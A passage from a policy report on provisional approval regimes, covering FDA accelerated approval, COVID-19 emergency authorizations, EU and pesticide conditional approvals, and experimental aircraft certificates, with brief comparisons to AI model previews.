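Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a process called accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious condition before trials have shown that it helps people live longer or feel better. The company must then run further trials to test whether it does. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York set deadlines for safety reports, but none gives a general-purpose model a similar provisional status that its developer must later justify with new evidence.

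The pathway grew out of the AIDS crisis. According to BIO (2022), the biotechnology industry's trade association, patients and campaigners in the 1980s pressed the FDA to change how it reviewed drugs for fatal diseases with no cure. Cancer drugs later accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports 278 accelerated approvals by 2021 and cites an analysis in which half had become full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

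### What a company must show before and after approval

Most accelerated approvals rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a laboratory result or scan that may predict a benefit to the patient but does not itself show one. A trial can take years to show whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, but a scan can show within months whether a tumor has shrunk.

Some surrogates are much more reliable than others. Lower LDL cholesterol predicts fewer heart attacks so well that the FDA accepts it for ordinary approval. For accelerated approval, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The FDA regulation *Approval based on a surrogate endpoint* requires "adequate and well-controlled clinical trials" showing that the drug changes the surrogate. The company can use epidemiology, knowledge of the disease or other evidence to show that the surrogate is likely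 to predict a benefit.

A company must meet the usual legal standard of evidence when it proves the drug's effect on the surrogate, but a reasonable prediction is enough for the link between the surrogate and the patient's health. BIO's argument that these drugs meet the same standard as any others is therefore true only of their effect on the surrogate.

Surrogates also predict only a drug's benefits, so a drug can slow a tumor and still fail to extend lives if its side effects kill enough patients. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumor growth. Four later trials found no improvement in survival, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues link to more deaths from the treatment itself. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

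After approval, the company must run a further trial to verify the drug's benefit. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue it diligently, if other evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

The FDA also requires the approved-uses section of a drug's label to describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit. That warning may never reach the patient, just as Microsoft's warning about preview models may reach only the business that buys them. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that doctors often know little about a drug's approval status or do not mention it. Patients would probably want to know. In one survey reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 45% of respondents were unwilling to pay for conditionally approved drugs.

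### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The main evidence for it came from a trial of 463 women, in which 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit looked clear, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate*.

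Some complications, such as bleeding in the brain, were less common among babies in the drug group. But the trial did not show fewer deaths or an improvement on a combined measure of illness, outcomes it was not designed to test. The FDA relied on the length of pregnancy, which it considered reasonably likely to predict healthier babies. It granted accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, on condition that the company complete a second trial.

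That trial enrolled 1,708 women and reported its results in 2019. The rate of early birth was 11% with Makena and 11.5% with the placebo. The rate of serious illness or death among newborns was 5.6% with Makena and 5.0% with the placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The approval had made this trial harder to run. Makena was already standard care in the United States, so few American women had a reason to risk getting a placebo. According to *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, only 22% of the participants were American, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. This gave Covis, which by then owned Makena, a reason to dispute the result. It argued that the trial had failed because these women were at lower risk than those in the first one.

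The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena on October 5, 2020. The company requested a hearing nine days later, the FDA granted the request in August 2021, and the hearing took place in October 2022. The fullest account of the hearing is *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* by Witten (2023), the FDA official who presided.

Covis conceded that the second trial had not verified a benefit. It proposed keeping the drug on sale for a smaller, higher-risk group while it ran another study. Its evidence included an analysis of 87 of the 1,708 women, using a measure that was not in the original plan. FDA staff applied one of the company's subgroup analyses to the first trial and did not get the same result. They also found no sign in either trial that the drug worked better for Black women or for other groups they examined.

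The FDA's outside advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit, and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked. They then voted 14–1 against leaving it on the market during a new trial.

In arguing to keep Makena, Covis said that premature birth disproportionately affects minority communities and that women there would have no alternative. Several medical organizations supported the company, and some patients said the drug had helped them. One adviser, Dr. Ellenberg, replied that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". Makena also had known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions.

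But Ellenberg also pointed out that no trial can prove a drug has no effect at all, and another adviser abstained for much the same reason. A company seeking approval has to show that its drug works, but once the drug is on sale, the debate can easily shift to whether the regulator has shown that it doesn't.

The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions on April 6, 2023, 12 years after approving it and more than three years after the second trial failed. Doctors could prescribe the drug until then.

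### Aduhelm

The case for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, was weaker from the start than the case for Makena, which had a strong early trial. Biogen applied for ordinary approval, and the FDA's advisers voted against it. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval instead, because Aduhelm cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain.

Regulators normally use a surrogate because they do not yet have results on the outcome that matters. In this case the FDA already had those results, and its advisers had found them unconvincing. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug, and Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of it. Biogen took the drug off the market in January 2024, according to the managed care journal AJMC (2025).

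Amyloid plaque has a poor record as a surrogate so far. Companies have run late-stage trials of eight antibodies that clear it, and only two, Leqembi and Kisunla, showed any sign of slowing mental decline. Clearing plaque is not enough to show that a drug works, though it may well help some patients.

In January 2025 the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a review of 24 accelerated approvals. It criticized three, which Axios (2025) named as Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Patients in the Exondys 51 trials had less than 1% of the normal level of a muscle protein, but key FDA staff thought at least 10% would be needed to predict a benefit.

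Investigators chose 10 of the 24 drugs after interviewees raised concerns about them, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to an internal council for advice. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation, unimplemented, in May 2026.

### How often later trials found a benefit

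In the best-known study of the pathway's results, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) used public FDA records to identify 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023. They counted each use of a drug separately because the FDA can approve one drug for several cancers. For their main result, they checked whether confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all of which had had more than five years to produce evidence.

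Trials had shown such a benefit for 20 of the 46 (43%) and had failed to show one for 19. The other seven had no results yet. Including those seven in the total makes the pathway's record look slightly worse than it may be. Among the 39 approvals with results, about half had shown a benefit.

The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine got it without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Of the 48 conversions to full approval in the study's larger group, only 19 were based on survival. Most of the others relied on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumor grew, and in one case the FDA granted full approval despite a negative trial. A drug can therefore be confirmed by passing a second indirect test, although accelerated approval seemed to promise much stronger evidence.

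Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study, said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it grants full approval, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

A trial can also miss a real benefit. Some cancer trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which is kinder to them but makes any difference in survival harder to detect. Some of the 19 drugs may have helped people in ways the trials could not show, but more than five years after approval, their makers had not produced evidence that they did.

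### Why confirmatory trials run late

In 2022 the inspector general found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that trials for 35 of those drugs were past their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were late.

That money helps explain the delays. A company already selling a drug gains relatively little from a good trial result and can lose the product after a bad one. Manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that the vast majority of companies act in good faith, which may be true, but even an honest company may put its best staff on a drug it can't yet sell rather than on a confirmatory trial for one it can.

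Recruiting patients is the other large problem, as Makena showed. The patient representative at the Makena hearing said that if someone offered her a place in a randomized trial while Makena was on the market, she "would find a way to get it". Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009, is an extreme case. No confirmatory trial was under way at the time, and doctors came to use the drug as part of standard treatment. The company also failed to settle on a dose for combining it with other drugs, and Folotyn came under new ownership in 2019. The new owner's trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

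Starting confirmatory trials early seems to speed up full approval. In FDA cancer data, drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it started later (Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*). Some of that gap may exist because well-organized companies with promising drugs tend to start their trials sooner.

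Withdrawal also tends to take longer than full approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers approvals from 1992 to 2022, reports a median of 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer uses that eventually lost their approval. The first negative results appeared between 12 and 113 months after approval, and withdrawal took another one to 47 months. Delay can itself be a warning, since drugs with late evidence also tended to offer less benefit and raise more safety concerns when the FDA approved them.

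Only three companies have ever appealed the withdrawal of an accelerated approval, over Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto (a drug for multiple myeloma). In most other cases, the company gave up the approval when the FDA asked.

Regulators can find it harder to refuse patients than to refuse companies. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Patients who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 for patients on a placebo. But families valued smaller gains in the trial, such as getting up from the floor faster, and the FDA gave the drug full approval for patients who could still walk.

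Several patients then died of liver failure, and the FDA told the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop shipping the drug. Parents campaigned to have it back, which is understandable for a fatal childhood disease with few treatments, and the agency reversed its decision for patients who could walk. A regulator that approves a drug early therefore cannot count on removing it later without public opposition.

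### The 2022 reforms

When the FDA created the accelerated approval pathway, it wrote that it expected confirmatory trials usually to be under way when it approved a drug. Congress gave it the power to require this 30 years later, in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of every year. According to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025), a health policy research center, the FDA must also set the conditions of the trial before it approves the drug.

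Under FDA draft guidance, as summarized by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, a confirmatory trial is "underway" if it has a realistic completion date, there is evidence of progress towards that date, and enrollment has started. A company that wants an exemption has to justify it.

Some evidence suggests that the faster withdrawal procedure works. Pepaxto left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it, compared with 30 months for Makena, whose case had started too early for the new rules to apply. But Pepaxto is only one drug, and Avastin took 11 months under the old procedure. The FDA has also become much more willing to withdraw approvals. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 between then and early 2026. This change began before Congress passed the reforms, so the law can't explain all of it.

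The rule on starting trials early may have less effect than it appears to. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* examined 133 cancer uses that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to regular approval or withdrew. Confirmatory trials had already begun at the time of approval for 100 of them, so the rule would have affected only the other quarter. But the study excluded approvals that were still unresolved, which probably include cases like Folotyn, where an early start would have helped most.

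The FDA has also been flexible. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The randomized part of an earlier trial had been negative. The company, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive with the approval. The company had until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. A strict rule that enrollment begin before approval would probably have delayed the drug further, since a small company may have no money for a trial until it has something to sell.

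Some confirmatory trials are still late. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano (2026) found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements as of January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. One of the drugs with an overdue requirement, for a type of lung cancer, could be suitable for more than 33,000 Americans. These figures are a weak test of the reforms because many of the trials may have begun before 2022. A few years of data on newer approvals would be a better test.

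The reforms also do not settle what happens after a trial fails. In November 2025, Sarepta published results for two of its older Duchenne drugs. Patients who took them for 96 weeks were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on a placebo. The company still plans to seek full approval.

The reforms also apply only to drugs on the accelerated pathway. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a July 2026 study of 385 cancer drug approvals over 20 years, which found that most were regular approvals based on surrogate endpoints rather than accelerated ones. Drugs with regular approval don't have to go through the same confirmation process. If the FDA accepts surrogates for regular approval, stricter duties for provisional drugs will miss many similarly uncertain cases.

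### Conditional approval in the EU and for pesticides

Other regulators have designed provisional approval differently, particularly in what happens when nobody acts.

| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorization | US conditional pesticide registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing at the start | Proof of benefit to patients | Comprehensive clinical data | Some required data on health or the environment |
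| What happens if nobody acts | The drug stays on sale | The authorization runs out after a year | The pesticide can stay on sale |
| When the regulator checks progress | Reports every 180 days | At each yearly renewal | No reliable tracking in 2013 |

In the EU, a company with a conditional authorization has to apply for renewal every year and report on the studies it still owes. Regulators can keep renewing, so the yearly renewal does not guarantee that a trial will finish. But the company has to justify keeping its drug on the market each time. In the US, by contrast, Makena stayed on sale for 30 months while the FDA argued for its removal.

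A regulator can approve a product on conditions and then fail to keep track of them, as happened with pesticides in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register a pesticide before it has all the required data, on the condition that the company supplies the rest by a deadline. *Pesticides* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the EPA could not reliably say how many of these registrations it had granted. Its database did not let staff update a pesticide's status after the company met the conditions. Staff had also classified pesticides as "conditional" when they only needed a new label.

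More seriously, the EPA could not reliably tell whether companies had sent in the missing data on time. It relied on noticing gaps during other work, such as when a company asked to change its registration. A pesticide could therefore be on sale for years without the agency seeing the evidence it had asked for. The environmental group NRDC had made similar complaints about clothianidin and nanosilver six months earlier, and wrote that GAO had found poor follow-up on two more pesticides.

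The EPA updated its guidance in 2013, but GAO did not record that an automated tracking system was in place until June 2024. By then the EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients. The FDA is well ahead in tracking. Outside researchers such as Dardouri and DiStefano can use its public database to calculate how late each trial is, including one that was late by a single day.

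### The case for early access

Defenders of accelerated approval can point to drugs that changed the course of a disease, originally the early HIV drugs and later Gleevec, for chronic myeloid leukemia. Merck says the pathway brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Merck has an interest in saying so, but Keytruda did significantly improve long-term survival in advanced melanoma. Patients with a year to live can't benefit from a drug that arrives in three years, however strong the evidence for it.

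Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed also saw the pathway as protection against "safety-only" approval, which would let a company sell a drug without showing that it works. Insurers might not pay for such drugs, and companies would have little reason to test them further.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what early access achieved. The researchers combined trial results with Medicare records on 90 cancer-drug uses approved between 2012 and 2020, and counted only patients who started a drug while its approval was still provisional. These patients, about 179,000 of them, gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total.

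Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gains, and four approvals appear to have shortened lives. About 48% of patients took drugs for uses with no survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as the limit of good value, although many patients and families would reject any such limit.

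A good argument for keeping the pathway is that nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter so much, and a stricter FDA might have delayed them along with the failures. But this does not justify slow trials. Among breast cancer drugs, uses with no survival benefit kept their provisional status for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 months for those that extended lives, so most patients who got early access took a drug that did not help them live longer. Naci and colleagues also estimated that if early access had never lasted more than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of each year of life gained would have fallen by about a third.

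## Emergency authorization of COVID-19 tests and treatments

In a public health emergency, the FDA can let people use a medical product on even less evidence than accelerated approval requires. Congress created this power, emergency use authorization, in 2004. The FDA used it during the H1N1 flu pandemic and the Zika outbreak, but on a much smaller scale than during COVID-19. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), the agency authorized 17 tests in a year for H1N1 and 320 in the first year of COVID-19.

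During the pandemic, the FDA let manufacturers sell antibody tests without authorization. It authorized hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence and revoked the authorization within three months. It held vaccines to a much higher standard than the law required.

### The legal standard and its conditions

The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies authorizations. The FDA can then authorize a product if the disease is serious or life-threatening and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2021) requires the agency to consider data from well-controlled trials only "if available". A company seeking accelerated approval, by contrast, needs such trials to show that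 its drug changes a surrogate endpoint.

GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that a manufacturer's emergency request for a test was usually 100 to 200 pages long, compared with about 2,000 pages for full approval.

When the FDA authorizes an unapproved product for emergency use, it must attach conditions, as far as the emergency allows. Health workers and patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorization, what its main known benefits and risks are, and how much remains unknown. Patients must also be told about any alternatives, that they can refuse the product, and what may happen if they do. The FDA usually meets these requirements with short fact sheets, so patients are more likely to see the warning than they are with accelerated approval.

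The agency must also arrange for harmful effects to be monitored and reported. It can limit advertising, restrict who distributes or administers the product, and require the company to collect more data. For COVID-19 tests, it required developers to report suspected false results.

An authorization lasts until the health secretary ends the emergency declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The agency must review each authorization periodically and can revoke it once the product no longer meets the criteria. The revocation clause does not require a hearing like the one that helped keep Makena on sale. After a year, the agency must tell the company in writing what obstacles remain to full approval. But authorizations have no fixed expiry date, so a product can stay provisional for as long as the declaration lasts.

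### Antibody tests without review

The FDA was lenient towards antibody tests after a month in which its rules had been too strict. On February 4, 2020, it authorized a diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving the complete application. Contamination during manufacturing made the test unusable in many laboratories. By February 21 only seven public health laboratories were using it, and the FDA did not authorize another test until February 29. That day it also began letting qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests before review if they applied for authorization within 15 business days.

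Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection and cannot diagnose a current one. On March 16 the FDA allowed companies to sell them without ever applying for authorization. A company had to validate its own test, notify the agency, and state on test reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the results could not diagnose or rule out infection. The FDA meant to limit the tests to laboratories with special expertise.

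The agency had sensible reasons for this. Researchers wanted antibody tests quickly to find out how many people had been infected, and a wrong result seemed less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis. The agency's reviewers were also badly overworked. They normally handled around 100 test applications a year and soon received more than 100 a month.

But the FDA had dropped the deadline to apply, the part of the February policy that guaranteed an eventual review. The agency also lost a source of information, because the duty to report performance problems came with an authorization and did not apply to companies that sold antibody tests after only notifying the FDA.

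Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA they planned to sell antibody tests, according to Fierce Biotech. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market under the policy. The FDA had authorized only 12 antibody tests by May 4.

On the day the FDA revised its policy, Shah and Shuren (2020) described in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* how some companies had falsely claimed that the agency had approved or authorized their tests. Others had said that their tests could diagnose COVID-19 or that people could use them at home.

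The fullest explanation of what went wrong comes from two of the officials responsible, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical device center, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office. In a February 2021 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) excerpts at length, they called the March policy "flawed" and said that, with hindsight, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review. They also reported that some sellers were marketing products made by other, usually foreign, companies, and that false claims and falsified data were much more common than with diagnostic tests.

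Shuren and Stenzel placed some of the blame on the Trump administration. They noted that it had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy and had made insurers cover them at no cost to patients, even for uses that the science did not support (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). The two officials had an interest in sharing the blame, but they still concluded that their own policy had allowed the flood of tests.

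The required disclaimer could do little against this pressure. Dishonest sellers could omit or contradict it, and even if a seller printed it in full, a laboratory would still not know how often the test was wrong. Similarly, users cannot learn from the word "experimental" on an AI model which safety tests it failed. The disclaimer also ruled out using the tests for diagnosis. Meanwhile, the government was encouraging people to use them for decisions almost as important, such as whether it was safe to go back to work, although nobody yet knew whether antibodies protected people from a second infection.

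### Why a small error rate misleads

Even a legitimate and fairly accurate test could mislead people in the spring of 2020, because few of them had been infected. Sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without antibodies who test negative. The table shows how a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would perform on 10,000 people.

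| Share who have antibodies | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

In the first row, 500 people have antibodies and the test finds 450 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500 people, which is 475. So someone who tests positive is slightly more likely to lack antibodies than to have them. CDC (2020) used the same example to warn doctors in May.

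The errors also affect research, the main reason for allowing the tests. In this example 925 people test positive, so a survey that didn't correct for the errors would put the infection rate at 9.25% when it was really 5%. Researchers can make this correction if they know the test's true error rates, but for an unreviewed test they had only the rates the manufacturer claimed.

One solution is to give everyone who tests positive a second test of a different design. CDC calculated that, with two tests of this accuracy, a positive result on both would be right about 95% of the time. The second test would also miss some people with antibodies, so the pair would find only 405 of the 500 who had them. For a person deciding whether to take risks at work, the more reliable positive result is worth the missed cases, but laboratories had to know that they needed a second test.

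These figures also describe real products that the FDA authorized. In May 2020, the agency recommended that antibody tests have at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* lists almost exactly those results for RapCov, a rapid test. At 5% prevalence, a positive result from RapCov is right 49.6% of the time. For one of Abbott's laboratory tests, with a specificity of 99.6%, less than five percentage points higher than RapCov's, the figure is about 93%.

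Review made the tests more trustworthy mainly by establishing and publishing these numbers. Laboratories could then use them to choose the better test or plan to use two.

### Government testing and the May reversal

On May 4 the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within 10 business days of notifying the agency. Companies already selling tests had 10 business days from the new policy's date. They could keep selling while the FDA reviewed their data, but those that chose not to apply had to stop distributing their tests. The agency also set recommended accuracy levels for the first time and said it would publicly identify companies that missed the deadline.

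The government had meanwhile started checking antibody tests itself. The National Cancer Institute ran them on a standard panel of frozen blood samples, 30 with antibodies and 80 without. FDA officials said this was the first time the government had tested such products to inform its regulatory decisions. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorization requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The FDA had sent some of these tests to the institute because it needed more data on them, so the tests evaluated may have been worse than average.

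The panel was too small to determine precisely how accurate a test was, so it was better at exposing bad tests than at proving that good ones were accurate enough for mass screening. For example, Access Bio's CareStart EZ test produced no false positives on the 80 samples without antibodies, but by the FDA's calculation, that result is still statistically compatible with a test whose positive results are wrong about half the time when 5% of the people tested have antibodies.

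By February 1, 2021, the FDA had removed 225 antibody tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 companies on an import alert, which lets officials stop shipments at the border. The 225 tests probably include some whose makers never applied for authorization, so not all of them were necessarily inaccurate. Nobody knows how many people received false results before the agency acted.

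### Diagnostic tests and the end of leniency

The FDA's experience with diagnostic tests suggests that a deadline to apply for authorization helps but does not make early use safe. The agency analyzed 125 authorization requests from laboratories that had developed their own tests and found design or validation problems in 82. Patients could have received wrong results for weeks or months before the FDA reviewed a test. But the agency eventually saw the data and could order corrections.

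Commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests mostly waited for authorization even though they were allowed to sell first. One told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for its test without an authorization. Authorization also gives a company some protection from lawsuits. The government had required insurers to cover antibody tests, however, which probably explains part of why the manufacturers of those tests behaved differently. A regulator may get more applications by attaching something valuable to approval than by threatening companies that don't apply.

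A looser evidence standard can also work without skipping review. Early in the pandemic, developers struggled to get samples from infected patients, so the FDA let them use "contrived" samples, made by adding virus material to human specimens. It authorized 59 tests on this basis. It later sent a standard set of samples to developers of molecular tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, so that laboratories could compare the products. The agency thus gathered better evidence on tests it had first accepted on weaker evidence. It had not planned to do this for antibody tests.

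The FDA's leniency toward unreviewed COVID-19 tests was hard to end. On September 30, 2021, the agency was still tolerating 370 of them, alongside 412 tests that it had authorized. Officials told GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of tests grew, but the FDA did not start to phase out the practice until November. It had no policy on when such leniency should begin or end. GAO recommended that it write one, and the health department agreed.

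### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, for some patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Laboratory experiments suggested that the drugs might act against the virus, but there was very little evidence from patients. The best-known study, from France, compared 20 treated patients with 16 others and did not assign treatment at random. President Trump had promoted hydroxychloroquine, and critics accused the agency of giving in to political pressure.

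The authorization was narrower than its publicity suggested, covering only drugs from the national stockpile and only patients who could not take part in a clinical trial. The second condition helped avoid the recruitment problem that Makena's trial had faced, because hospitals were supposed to consider a trial before using hydroxychloroquine from the stockpile.

On April 24 the FDA warned that hydroxychloroquine could cause dangerous heart rhythms. On June 5 the researchers running RECOVERY, a large randomized trial in British hospitals, announced that 25.7% of patients on the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial gave no sign that the drug saved lives. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days, because it had concluded that the drugs were unlikely to work and that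 their potential benefits no longer outweighed the risks.

Hydroxychloroquine lost its authorization 10 days after the RECOVERY announcement, far faster than Makena was withdrawn. The legal standard made this easier, because the FDA only had to conclude that the product no longer met the criteria for authorization. The absence of a company fighting to keep the authorization also helped. The government agency that had requested it also asked the FDA to revoke it.

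Revoking an authorization quickly does not fully make up for granting it on weak evidence. The decisive trial, RECOVERY, was British, and the FDA had not made it a condition of the authorization. If the trial had moved more slowly, hydroxychloroquine might have stayed authorized for much longer. Even after the revocation, doctors could still prescribe the drug for COVID-19 because it already had full approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Early demand had also caused shortages for patients with lupus, for whom there was good evidence that the drug helped.

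### Vaccines

The same law applied to COVID-19 vaccines, but the FDA asked for much more evidence because the vaccines would be given to very large numbers of healthy people. In October 2020, it told manufacturers that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases in a large placebo-controlled trial, with safety data covering a median of at least two months after the final dose. The legal standard of "may be effective" is a minimum, and the agency can require stronger evidence when a mistake would harm more people.

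Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine trial had about 44,000 participants. Among those included in the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group developed COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group, or 95% effectiveness. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11, 2020 and gave it full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

Even a trial of that size cannot reliably detect very rare harms. About 22,000 people in it received the vaccine, so a side effect that affects one person in a million would have had about a 2% chance of appearing even once. The FDA and CDC therefore needed to keep monitoring for side effects once millions of people were being vaccinated.

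Anyone could report a suspected side effect to a national database, and vaccination providers had to report serious ones as a condition of the authorization. Such reports can reveal a possible problem quickly, but some people fall ill by coincidence after any vaccination. Researchers therefore also used health records to compare how often vaccinated people fell ill with the rates among similar people or in comparable periods, to see whether an illness was more common than expected.

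In April 2021 this monitoring found six cases of an unusual kind of blood clot among recipients of more than 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. European regulators had recently linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, so American officials knew what to look for. On April 13 the FDA and CDC recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They found more cases during the pause, but lifted it after 10 days and added a warning. In June the FDA warned about heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, a rare effect seen mostly in young men.

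The pause left some people without a vaccine and may have damaged confidence in the other vaccines, but it gave doctors time to learn how to recognize the clots and avoid a common treatment that could make them worse. The FDA took until May 2022 to limit Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. By then officials had confirmed 60 cases of the clotting disorder, nine of them fatal. The vaccine never received full approval, and the FDA revoked its authorization in June 2023 at the company's request, after the last doses the government had bought had expired.

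## Experimental aircraft and spaceflight with informed consent

To sell a new type of aircraft in the United States, a manufacturer normally has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets federal safety standards. People can fly an aircraft that has not been through this process if they get an experimental certificate, but the FAA restricts where and why they fly and whom they carry. By contrast, people who relied on unreviewed COVID-19 antibody tests had little protection beyond a disclaimer.

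The FAA also oversees commercial spaceflight. It has strict rules to protect people on the ground, but Congress has largely stopped it from writing rules to protect passengers, who must give written consent instead.

### What an experimental certificate allows

The FAA issues experimental certificates only for the purposes listed in the federal rule *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* (eCFR), which include testing new designs, training crews, air racing and market surveys. Most go to amateur-built aircraft. Amateurs must have done more than half of the construction work on these aircraft for their own education or recreation, though most builders now start from a commercial kit.

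A homebuilt aircraft's certificate normally has no expiry date. An aircraft that has flown safely for 30 years is still "experimental" because the label means the design never went through ordinary certification, not that anyone is still testing it.

eCFR's *Identification and Registration Marking* requires the operator to display the word "experimental" near each entrance to the cabin or cockpit, in letters between two and six inches high. The pilot must also tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental. The people at risk therefore get the warning just before the flight, whereas a warning on a provisional drug may reach only the doctor.

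Without special permission, pilots can fly experimental aircraft only by day and under visual flight rules, and must keep away from densely populated areas and congested airways. They must also tell air traffic controllers that the aircraft is experimental.

In 2008, the FAA's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* banned experimental aircraft from carrying people or property for hire. The current rule, as reproduced in *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* by the flight-training company Angle of Attack, bans paid carriage only in listed kinds of operation, including any that require an airline's or commercial operator's certificate. It therefore still bans the flights that would expose the most passengers. Google also added exceptions to its ban on using AI previews in live products, but its exceptions let businesses offer a preview to the public.

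Under a separate "provisional" certificate, if the manufacturer or the FAA decides that an aircraft needs a change to be safe, nobody may fly it until the manufacturer has made the change and the FAA has approved it, according to the eCFR. Passengers must have a proper interest in the flight or specific authorization from both the manufacturer and the FAA.

### Test flights before passengers

*The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) is the best account of how this works for homebuilt aircraft. It is a study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents. The rules below are those the study described in 2012.

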